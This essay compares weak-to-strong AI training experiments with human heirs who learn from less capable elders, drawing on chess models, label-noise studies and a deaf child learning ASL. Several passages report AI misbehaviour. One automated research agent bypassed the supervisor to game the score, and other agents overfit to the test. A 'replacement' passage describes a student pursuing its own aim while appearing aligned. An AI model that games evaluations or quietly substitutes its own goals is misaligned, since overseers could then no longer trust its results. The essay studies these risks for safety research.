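# Learning from Less Capable Elders: The Human Record and Weak-to-Strong AI Training

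## Elders, heirs and weak-to-strong experiments

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable AI model learns from answers supplied by a less capable one. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the experiment in 2023 as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. People have long been in a comparable position, as parents raise children who come to know more than they do and pupils overtake their teachers. In both settings, the learner receives instruction that is partly wrong from a teacher who mostly does not know where the mistakes are. The question here is what the learner does with that instruction when the mistakes are honest, since a teacher who lies raises different problems.

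### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

The models in these experiments are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set those values. During pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network over weeks or months, and adjusts the values when the network makes mistakes. The result is a base model, which holds broad information but is not specialised for any task. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one task. In these experiments, each of those examples has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "positive" for a favourable film review or the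 best move in a chess position.

Labels normally come from a source that is better at the task than the model being trained. In distillation, a common technique, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". DeepSeek, for example, used outputs of its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones. Weak-to-strong training does the reverse, training a strong model on labels from a weaker source.

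One reason to expect weak-to-strong training to fail is that fine-tuning pushes the student to match its supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones. With unlimited training data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would be exactly as good as its supervisor. But the student may need very little teaching. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether code does what the user asked for, so the labels only have to bring that out.

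### The three steps of the experiment

Burns and colleagues worked with base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 collections of language questions, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Each experiment had the same three steps.

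The researchers first make the supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on half of the training data, with the correct answers. The small model then answers the questions in the other half, and its answers, including the wrong ones, become the weak labels. The researchers use separate halves because a model can memorize the answers it trained on, and labels repeated from memory would hide its weakness. For the language questions, the labels are probabilities (such as 70 per cent "yes"), which pass some of the supervisor's uncertainty on to the student. For chess, the label is the single move the supervisor rates most likely.

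Next they fine-tune a large model, the student, on the weak labels. It gets no correct answers during this training.

Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on the ground truth, the correct answers. This comparison student's score is the ceiling, and it stands for what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the teaching. The researchers then compare the three scores on test questions, with a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

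PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, the student 80 per cent and the comparison student 90 per cent. The gap between the supervisor and the comparison student is 30 points, and the student has closed 20 of them, so the PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means that it matched the comparison student despite the bad labels, and a negative PGR means that it did worse than the supervisor.

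The design is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores its methods on the same scale from 0 to 1. The full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives a substantial gap between the weak and strong models as one reason for choosing the pair. This is sensible, because if the ceiling in the example were 62 per cent instead of 90, one point of luck on the test would move the PGR by 0.5.

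PGR is an incomplete measure. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) points out that beating one's supervisor and matching a student trained on clean labels are separate benchmarks, and that neither implies the other. The student in the example met only one of them. A high PGR also does not prove that the student learned anything from its supervisor. In Anthropic's study, one of the AI agents searching for better methods noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to pick that answer and bypassed the supervisor, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

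PGR also doesn't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes a student copies. If the supervisor gets 60 of 100 test questions right, one student might get the same 60 right, correct 20 of the 40 mistakes and repeat the other 20. Another might get 10 of those 60 wrong, but correct 30 mistakes and repeat only 10. Both score 80 and have a PGR of 0.67, though the first copied twice as many mistakes. For this reason, Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

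### Elders, heirs and the matter of timing

An elder is a person who passes on skills, beliefs or values to someone who is, or later becomes, more capable in that area. The more capable person is the heir. An elder need not be a relative or an adult, since older children teach younger ones in many societies.

An heir can be "more capable" than an elder in several ways, which do not always occur together. The heir may be better at learning, like a small child picking up a language beside a parent who learned it as an adult. The heir may already know more, like a doctor who listens to her father's home remedies. Or the heir may become more skilled later, like an apprentice who starts out knowing nothing and after twenty years does finer work than the master.

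A student model already has its advantage before it trains on any weak labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes a student that brings hard, widely useful skills from its pretraining and a weak teacher that adds an easier, specialised one. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some of the large models solved more puzzles with no fine-tuning than after training by a much weaker supervisor.

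Children, by contrast, usually learn from people more capable than they are. A five-year-old is worse than her parents at nearly everything they teach her and cannot pick out the bad advice. She may overtake them, but only decades later. So when a grown woman does not share her father's mistaken belief, she may never have accepted it, or she may have accepted it at six and dropped it at thirty. The machine experiment tests only whether the student picks up the mistake, because the researchers score it after one brief course of fine-tuning. A child may also copy an error because she is still less capable than her parents, so her copying is poor evidence about a learner who was stronger from the start. Burns and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is inferred from the two designs. The doctor and her father are a closer match to the machine case than the five-year-old is.

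Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results stay similar when third-graders, aged eight or nine, label the data for the strongest models. They also list ways in which their set-up may make the student's results look better than a future model's would be. For example, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which would make human errors easy to imitate, but today's students have had little chance to learn how small models behave. A child may resemble the future model more than today's student does in this respect, since she has watched her parents for years and can imitate them very well.

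### Recovery, copying and replacement

A learner gets labels, which are a supervisor's answers or an elder's words and conduct. These can differ from the intent, which is what the supervisor or elder meant to convey. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the research, gives the central question as whether the strong model will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent" on problems where the supervisor can give only incomplete or flawed labels. The experiments use the ground truth to represent that intent, but people learning from elders seldom have an equivalent.

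Suppose a farmer wants his land to stay fertile for his grandchildren, but teaches his daughter to plough straight up and down the hillside, which lets the rain carry off the soil. If she ploughs along the contours instead to keep the soil in place, that is recovery, in which the learner follows the teacher's intent where the labels are wrong. If she ploughs up and down as he did, that is copying. If she understands what he wanted but runs the land for the largest harvest she can get before selling it, that is replacement, in which the learner substitutes its own aim for the teacher's.

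Replacement is easy to miss because it can look like recovery from the outside. The daughter who means to sell might also plough along the contours for a few years if that raised the price. Tests with only two possible answers can hide replacement too, because a student that departs from a wrong label gives the right answer whatever its reason. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) provides some evidence on machines. It studied weak-to-strong training with a second, conflicting target, and found that the strong student sometimes sacrificed performance on the intended target in areas the weak model knew nothing about. Stronger students did this more often, but the paper acknowledges that this may be because they know more of the material that their supervisor labels wrongly. Replacement therefore remains a real possibility for machines, but these results don't measure it cleanly.

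### How people pass things on

The student model in the basic experiment has one supervisor, whereas people learn from many others. Research on cultural evolution, which studies how beliefs and practices spread and change, distinguishes three routes of transmission: vertical, from parents to children; oblique, from other adults such as teachers; and horizontal, between peers (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*). According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of field studies, learning from parents seems to leave less room for innovation and is more common where conditions are stable, while learning from other children spreads new information quickly.

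Parents matter less than one might assume, at least for practical skills. Among the Baka of southeastern Cameroon, parents and grandparents took part in only 5 per cent of children's subsistence activities, according to *Social Networks and Knowledge Transmission Strategies among Baka Children, Southeastern Cameroon*, although an adult was often within sight or earshot. The people children learn from vary between societies. For *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, researchers in southern Ethiopia watched children for two hours each and counted the times they learned something from someone. Children of the Nyangatom, herders with a strict age hierarchy, learned from parents and other adults more often than children of the Koygu, egalitarian hunter-gatherers. The people children learn from also change with age. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural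 Change*, a paper on how people adapt to a new culture, describes children as learning first from their parents and, by adolescence, mainly from other members of society. *Context congruence* similarly describes learning from peers as dominant in later childhood.

So an heir who avoids a parent's mistake may have learned the right answer from a friend or a schoolteacher rather than working it out from what the parent taught.

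Shared mistakes are also hard to interpret. Tamariz and colleagues surveyed 1,905 students at an Australian university, along with many of their parents, grandparents and friends. Students resembled their parents closely in religiosity (a correlation of 0.59) and hardly at all in reading habits (0.08). But the researchers warn that resemblance does not prove transmission, because genes and shared surroundings also make relatives alike, and people choose friends who are like themselves. A similar problem arises in weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues' supervisors and students were all pretrained on the same data, so a student could share its supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the supervisor. If the comparison student, which was trained on correct answers, also makes the mistake, the weak labels probably did not cause it.

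### What a comparable human study would measure

To be comparable with the machine results, a human study needs the same three measurements: the performance of the elder, the heir, and a similar person who was taught well. The elder's score is needed to tell whether the heir improved on the elder. The well-taught peer provides a ceiling, because an heir who beats a very poor teacher may still have lost most of what better teaching would have given. Such studies exist; for example, *When learners surpass their models* (2004) compared the American Sign Language of a deaf boy, Simon, with that of both his parents, who had learned it late, and of eight children of native signers.

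Even then the match is imperfect, because the comparison student is a copy of the same model and differs only in its labels, while two children differ in many ways. A good human study would therefore also record what else the heir had access to and the heir's age at testing. Tamariz and colleagues' survey is large, but it cannot yield anything like a PGR because it measures likeness, and religiosity has no answer key.

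There are three main views on what the human record implies for weak-to-strong training. The first is that capable heirs tend to recover what their elders meant. The second is that heirs copy their elders' errors, including errors they were able to notice. The third is that human heirs surpass their elders, but by means that a student model lacks. The views differ on five points: which errors pass from teacher to learner, whether a more capable learner copies less, what heirs can check without their elders, how heirs judge what an elder means, and what happens to values, which cannot be checked against a set of correct answers.

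## What strong models learned from weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues published their experiment in December 2023. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones they used, but researchers still compare new methods with the experiment's results.

In almost every pairing, the student did better than its supervisor. The researchers only fine-tuned the large model on the small model's answers, a procedure they call naive fine-tuning. How much of the gap the student closed depended heavily on the task.

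### Results on the three tasks

The 22 language tasks covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. Even with the weakest supervisors, students reached a PGR above 0.2, and the largest students often passed 0.5. PGR rose with the sizes of both the supervisor and the student.

The results for chess were different. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could pass 0.4 when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor. For any given supervisor, PGR was lower for larger students. This can happen partly because a larger student has a higher ceiling, which widens the gap it has to close. But the students' accuracy also levelled off, so the larger models did not use most of their extra ability.

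The results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. This matters because the task is the closest to how companies shape a chatbot's behaviour. They train a "reward model" on people's choices between replies, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that human supervision used in this simple way will probably not be enough for models that surpass people. They could not explain why the results were so much worse for preferences than for the language tasks.

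### Signs of copying

The researchers looked for copying by measuring agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 60 of those shared answers can be correct, so the student must be repeating at least 20 of the supervisor's mistakes.

With naive fine-tuning, the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held on all three tasks and at every model size, although larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did.

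Copying also seemed to increase during training. The student's accuracy usually kept rising when the gap between the two models was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose and then began to fall well before the student had gone through the training data once. Because the student had seen no example twice, ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen many times, cannot explain the decline. The student more likely learned the general idea of the task first and the supervisor's typical errors later.

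To measure how much this hurt performance, the researchers checked what would have happened if they had stopped training at the best moment. PGR would have been about 0.05 higher on the preference task and 0.15 higher on the language tasks. They needed the correct answers to find that moment, so this is not a usable training method. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically. Its limits on the student's error imply that too much training on weak labels can make the student rely on them too heavily.

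The student's answers do not show everything it has learned, however. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct answers to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that reads an answer off the network's internal activity. The probe was right 72 per cent of the time on the untouched large model and 78 per cent after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably more often than the student itself. Full fine-tuning on correct answers reached 82 per cent. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, while also teaching it to give some wrong ones. People supervising a model on questions they cannot answer would have no correct answers to fit such a probe.

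### Three remedies

Burns and colleagues tried a different remedy on each task. For the language tasks they added a "confidence loss". Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from a target. In naive fine-tuning the target is the supervisor's label. The confidence loss also rewards the student for being sure of its own answer, even where the supervisor disagrees. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, gives its simplest form as:

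loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer, rounded)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. The formula trains the student on a blend of its own answer and the supervisor's. Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, and the student gives it 20 per cent. The student's answer is rounded to "no", or 0 per cent, so the blended target is 35 per cent. That still means "no", whereas naive fine-tuning would have pulled the student towards 70. If the student had also leaned towards "yes", the target would have been 85 per cent, and the agreement would have made the student more confident.

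With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly by reducing the number of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeated. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on. But smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss, and on some tasks it made little difference or did harm. This is roughly what one would expect, since relying on its own answers helps a student only if those answers are good.

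For chess, the researchers used "bootstrapping", which replaced one large step with several small ones. The weak model's answers were used to train a somewhat larger model, whose answers were used to train a second, larger intermediate model, and that model's answers were used to train the largest student. This kept the gap between teacher and student small at each step, and PGR on chess was high for small gaps. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. In early trials, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences, where small gaps had never been much of an advantage.

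The remedy for the preference task was to train the student without labels before it saw any weak ones. The researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including bad replies, with no information about which replies people had preferred. They wanted to make the subject more prominent in the model so that training on the weak labels could build on it. PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the comparison student received the same extra training, which raised the ceiling. Also stopping training at the best moment would have brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of this gain may have come from the texts themselves, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

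No remedy worked on all three tasks.

### Replication and the choice of labels

The basic result, that a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor, has held up better than the remedies. EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) and a student with 8 billion. After EleutherAI excluded four data sets on which every model was close to perfect, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 that remained.

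The confidence loss did better than naive fine-tuning on 16 of those 21 data sets, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect from it on models of about this size. EleutherAI also tried letting the student relabel its own training data and start again, and discarding the most suspicious-looking tenth of the labels. Neither method consistently improved the results. The group suggests that naive fine-tuning may already bring out nearly all the knowledge a model of this size has about these tasks.

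Others have had more success choosing which labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer by itself. The strong model learned from its own answers to those questions and from the supervisor's answers to the rest. This beat the competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is right. The strong model trains only on labels that pass. The filter needs a small set of correct answers to learn from, so this is an easier problem than the original one.

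Having several weak supervisors can also help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned how much weight to give each one. It typically gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no information about how well any of them performed.

### The 2026 automated researchers

Anthropic's study of April 2026 returned to chatbot preferences, the task on which Burns and colleagues had the least success. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, both tiny by commercial standards. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, devising methods, running experiments and sharing results. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000,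 they had reached 0.97.

That score probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods to the test. The trials on other subjects are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' best method, unchanged, to mathematics and computer code. According to Anthropic, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human researchers' best. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, and those were much poorer for code.

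Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, does much more than train on the supervisor's labels. Before any fine-tuning, the strong model judges each pair of replies several times, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of question, such as those where its confidence was low. Without correct answers to check against, it finds the error rates that best explain the labels, given the strong model's judgments. It then combines each label with the strong model's judgment using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence, so that the strong model's judgment counts for more where the supervisor looks unreliable. The student trains on the combined labels, its answers improve the estimates, and the cycle repeats.

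Wen and colleagues tried this method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so it seems nobody tried the 0.97 method at that scale. The trial failed because Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect their prompt was at fault, since it had the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

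Later work in 2026 has not settled whether such methods still work in large models. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) improved an 8-billion-parameter student using two weaker models, of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. At each word, they added the difference between the two weak models' predictions to the prediction of the student's original version, rather than having the student imitate either weak model. Subtracting cancels the weaknesses that the two small models share and leaves what the better one has gained. The student's average score on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0 to 23.0 per cent, though the better of the two weak models scored only 14.9. Its score on code rose by about one point.

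Anthropic's follow-up used much larger models but addressed a different question. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents design training to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version close to the released model's scores on the ten faults studied. But the agents could measure their progress with existing public benchmarks for these faults, whereas a weak supervisor by definition has no such reliable measure.

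### People as the weak supervisors

All of these experiments use a small model in place of a person. No one appears to have published the test with third-graders that Burns and colleagues proposed. *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, by sevdeawesome, describes a model trained on third-grade questions that did almost as well on a college-level exam as one trained on college-level questions. That experiment didn't test weak supervision, because the third-grade questions had correct labels, whereas a third-grader's labels would often be wrong.

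Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested adults in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They showed people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five annotators got 60 per cent of the test pairs right. A large model that had learned from correct labels got about 80 per cent, so people were the weaker party on this task. When the model was instead given 48 pairs with the annotators' labels as examples, it fell short of what it could do. This is some evidence that poor human labels hold a strong model back. But it is a harsh test of recovery, because only 53.8 per cent of those 48 labels were right, and labels that close to chance convey very little of what the annotators were trying to do.

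The same researchers compared human labels with a method that uses no labels from outside. The strong model searches for a set of answers that fit together, which the method scores as:

score = α × (how well the model can predict each answer from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

A model trained on its own answers came slightly closer to people's collective judgement than one trained on individual people's labels. The task was to judge which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, and the answer key was the majority view of four people. The model trained on its own answers scored 68.0 per cent, and the model trained on individuals' labels scored 65.5.

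Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average it matched a chatbot trained with Anthropic's regular human labels, doing better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The researchers don't compare this result with the 2026 trial, but the comparison gives some support to their suspicion about that failure. Sonnet 4 evidently had usable preferences between replies, and a different way of questioning it revealed them.

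The method failed when the supervisor's preference was one the model could not have guessed, which matters for any approach that relies on the student's own judgement. The researchers invented a person who likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to pick the better poem of each pair. It did no better than chance. Nothing in its pretraining connected good poems with the sun, so it could have learned this preference only from the person's labels. A student can correct a supervisor's mistakes about honesty or arithmetic because it already has some idea of what those are, but it has no such knowledge of an unusual preference.

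In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small chess models from scratch on online games played by a great many people, none rated above a set limit. Unlike the students in weak-to-strong experiments, these models started with no advantage over their teachers. Even so, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500.

The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which imitates its players exactly, making each move as often as they do, cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of the players find the best move, while the other 60 per cent choose many different bad ones. An exact imitator finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, while a model that always picks the most popular move finds it every time.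 The chess models surpassed their players only when the researchers set them to almost always choose the most likely move.

The vote works only if the players' mistakes differ. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in the games. By the same reasoning, a class of third-graders who make different mistakes might teach a model more than any one of them knows, but the model would also learn any misconception that most of the class shared.

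## The view that capable heirs recover what their elders meant

According to the first view, a capable learner can learn from a poor teacher because the lesson only has to show what the subject is. The learner already knows much of what the teacher is trying to convey, or can work it out, and so follows the teacher's intent and drops the mistakes. If children have usually outgrown their elders in this way, people may be able to train AI systems more capable than themselves, even with labels that are often wrong. No single researcher has set out the whole view, which combines an argument about machines with evidence from children, most of it about language.

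### Bringing out what the student already knows

AI researchers call the machine version elicitation, because the training draws out knowledge instead of adding it. Burns and colleagues expect this to work because a strong model should already have learned the task well in pretraining. The model could match most of the supervisor's labels in at least two ways: by giving the right answer, which it can more or less do already, or by answering as the supervisor would, which requires learning a small model's particular weaknesses. Brief fine-tuning should favour giving the right answer, because that changes the model less.

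Some of the evidence comes from prompting, in which the model sees a few examples with their answers but gets no fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of their language tasks, using five examples with correct answers. Most of the models did badly, but on many of the tasks the largest models did about as well as models fine-tuned on correct answers. Five examples are too few to teach someone to judge arguments or science questions, so the largest models must already have known how to do these tasks. The results were worse when the examples carried a weak supervisor's labels, so such labels can mislead even a student that knows the task.

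Burns and colleagues point out that their tests may make elicitation look easier than it will be. The pretraining text very probably included simple science questions like those in the tests, along with people's answers. A model that surpasses people could not have read answers to questions that nobody can answer. To test elicitation without such help, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a student pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images alone, without category labels. The student classified pictures much better than AlexNet did. This is only one trial, on a task that people do easily, but it suggests that a student can have usable knowledge without having seen the answers in pretraining.

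What the student already knows may also be wrong. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats weak labels as a way to bring out features latent in the strong model. It also assumes that nearly all the inputs the student sees belong to the intended task, so the inputs themselves largely show which task is meant. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) starts from a less favourable assumption, that the strong model's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased. It proves that a student trained on a blend of the two will not, in general, arrive at the truth, however much data it gets. For example, if the student's earlier training makes it overestimate some quantity by 4 units and its supervisor's labels are 10 units too high, every blend of the two is between 4 and 10 units too high, so the student can be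 much more accurate than its supervisor but never correct.

### Typos and wrong labels

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, shares its title with Burns and colleagues' paper. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader expects grammatical sentences, and most of the typos are ungrammatical. Because he can't predict them, he learns roughly what he would have learned from a corrected copy.

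The post connects this to a mathematical result that students surpass their supervisors when they can't copy the supervisors' mistakes without making additional ones. Suppose a supervisor misreads a joke and labels a favourable film review "negative", though it correctly labelled a hundred similar reviews "positive". To reproduce the mistake, the student would have to treat this review differently from the rest. If it can't tell them apart, copying the mistake would make it mislabel some of the others too, so it matches more of the supervisor's labels by ignoring the odd one.

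But a reader who knew the typesetter's habits could predict the typos, and the post argues that a strong enough student with enough labels will eventually learn its supervisor's errors. This takes a good deal of spare capacity. The post's example is software that imitates old game consoles, which needs a much more powerful computer than the original console. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so if the trend reverses at some point, their models had not reached it. The post also predicts that elicitation will take a student only about as far as the best work in its pretraining data, which in many fields is the best that people have done.

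In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, the neural-network pioneer recalled training a network to read handwritten digits with half the labels wrong. Its error rate fell to 5 per cent or less. Hinton compared the network to a student who dismisses half of what an adviser says as rubbish, listens to the rest and ends up smarter than the adviser.

Hinton and three colleagues had published an experiment of this kind in *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). They trained a small network on 50,000 images of digits, after replacing the correct label on a chosen share of the images with one of the other nine digits, picked at random. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network never saw a mislabelled image with its correct label. With every label correct, the network misread 1.01 per cent of new digits. Its error rate rose to 2.29 per cent with half the labels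 wrong and 8.23 per cent with 80 per cent wrong.

Arithmetic helps explain this. When 80 per cent of the labels for a numeral are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, each wrong digit gets about 9 per cent of the labels and the right one gets 20, so the correct label is still the most common. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on much noisier data, with 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one. The network still identified over 90 per cent of digits correctly, although the right digit had, on average, about eleven labels for every ten given to each of the others.

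So Hinton's comparison fits the result but is misleading about the cause. A student who calls an adviser's statement rubbish knows something the adviser doesn't, whereas the digit network started with no information about digits. It learned the most common label for images that look alike, which is the same kind of majority vote that let Zhang and colleagues' chess models surpass the players they learned from. As Guan and colleagues say, this works provided the teacher's errors are random. If the teacher had labelled every 7 as a 1, the network would have learned to do the same. Human advisers' errors are seldom random, since someone who misunderstands a subject tends to repeat the same mistake.

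Even random errors can carry over. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022) found that networks large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, tend to reproduce the errors on new cases. If a fifth of the cats in the training pictures are labelled "dog", the network will label roughly a fifth of new cats "dog" too. Guan and colleagues used a very small network, which may partly explain why theirs did so much better.

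### Simon

The human case closest to these experiments is Simon, the deaf boy whom Singleton and Newport tested at the age of seven for *When learners surpass their models*. Both of his parents were deaf and had learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15. They used it inconsistently and made many errors, and Simon learned ASL only from them.

The test covered ASL verbs of motion. A single verb can combine several morphemes, the smallest units of meaning in a language. The movement shows how something travels, the location shows where, and the handshape shows what kind of thing is moving. For the morphemes Newport (2016) reports in *Statistical language learning*, Simon's parents were correct about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, and Simon was correct almost 90 per cent of the time.

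Singleton and Newport did not calculate a PGR, but these scores allow a rough estimate. If the study's eight children of native signers had made no mistakes, the ceiling would have been 25 to 30 points above Simon's parents. Simon would have closed 15 to 20 points of that gap, for a PGR of about 0.6. The real ceiling was lower. Simon did about as well as the native signers' children on movement and location, so his PGR there was close to 1, which is higher than Burns and colleagues' student models usually reached with naive fine-tuning.

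Handshapes were a different matter. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, went back to the original scores and looked at some of the signs one by one:

| What was scored | Parents | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and location, correct | roughly 65–75% | about 20 points higher |
| Handshape for the secondary object, correct | 43% and 37% | 59% |
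| Sign for a plane, correct | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| Sign for a vehicle, one particular wrong form | 67% and 47% | 73% |

Simon improved on his parents for the secondary object (for example, the thing that the moving object passes or approaches), and his PGR was at least 0.3 whatever the other children scored. For the moving object, he was no more accurate overall than his parents. Their usual sign for a vehicle was wrong, and Simon used that wrong sign more consistently than they did (last row of the table).

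Linguists call this regularization: a learner uses a form more consistently than the people he learned it from. Mandelshtam and Komarova show that it can happen without any knowledge of what is correct. Their imaginary learner chooses between two forms, and its tendency to use the first can take any of several evenly spaced values from never to always. Each time it sees the first form, its tendency moves up one step, and each time it sees the second, down one step. If the elders use the first form a share ν of the time, and there are L steps from never to always, the learner's average use of it settles at:

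P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)], where λ = ν/(1 − ν)

If the elders use the first form 70 per cent of the time, upward steps are more than twice as common as downward ones, so the learner spends most of its time near the top. With ten steps, it uses the form about 93 per cent of the time on average. The elders used the wrong vehicle sign 57 per cent of the time on average, for which the formula gives 74 per cent, and Simon's figure was 73. The close match is partly luck, because ten steps is an arbitrary choice. But with any number of steps above one, the learner exaggerates whichever form is more common, whether or not it is correct.

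A learner can recover the correct sign even when the elders use it less than half the time. Simon's parents used the correct sign for a plane only 28 per cent of the time on average, but Simon used it 67 per cent of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova explain that a learner can do this if the elders' errors are divided among several wrong signs, each rarer than the right one. The same arithmetic applies to the mislabelled digits.

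Simon's case is therefore good evidence that a child can turn inconsistent teaching into a consistent rule, but weaker evidence that a child can tell which rule is correct. His parents presumably meant to use standard ASL, and he recovered it where they were mostly right but copied them where they were mostly wrong. This was not elicitation in Burns and colleagues' sense, since he could not have known any ASL signs before his parents used them. He may have brought a more general preference for some patterns over others. Newport reports that learners of invented languages, and children more than adults, shift them towards patterns that are common in real languages. Such a preference could help a child learn grammar, but not how to sign "vehicle".

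Simon was also only one child, but Newport mentions a second study, by Ross, in which other children of late learners made ASL more consistent in the same way. In their review of the field, *On the Reliability of the Notion of Native Signer and Its Risks*, Zorzi, Giustolisi and colleagues (2022) write that deaf children with non-native signing parents surpass them and come close to native peers, but are "still not native-like". Simon's scores are compatible with this, since he matched his peers on most morphemes but fell behind on handshapes. He may have caught up later. Singleton and Newport suggest that at seven he may have been performing like a younger native signer, and Mandelshtam and Komarova's learner takes longer to settle when its elders are less consistent.

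### Parents' signing skill

Capable children do not always make up for poor teaching. For deaf children, the quality of their parents' signing matters, at least for vocabulary. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who start learning to sign only after the child is born. Among 44 such children in the United States, most of them under five, those whose parents understood ASL better knew more signs. The relationship was not detectable at around a year and a half, but it was clear at around two and a half and stronger at around four.

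This is consistent with Simon's results, because learning a rule differs from learning vocabulary. A child who sees the right verb form seven times out of ten can settle on it, but even a very able child can't learn the sign for "squirrel" from parents who never use it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found the same limit in machines, using an invented person who loved poems about the sun.

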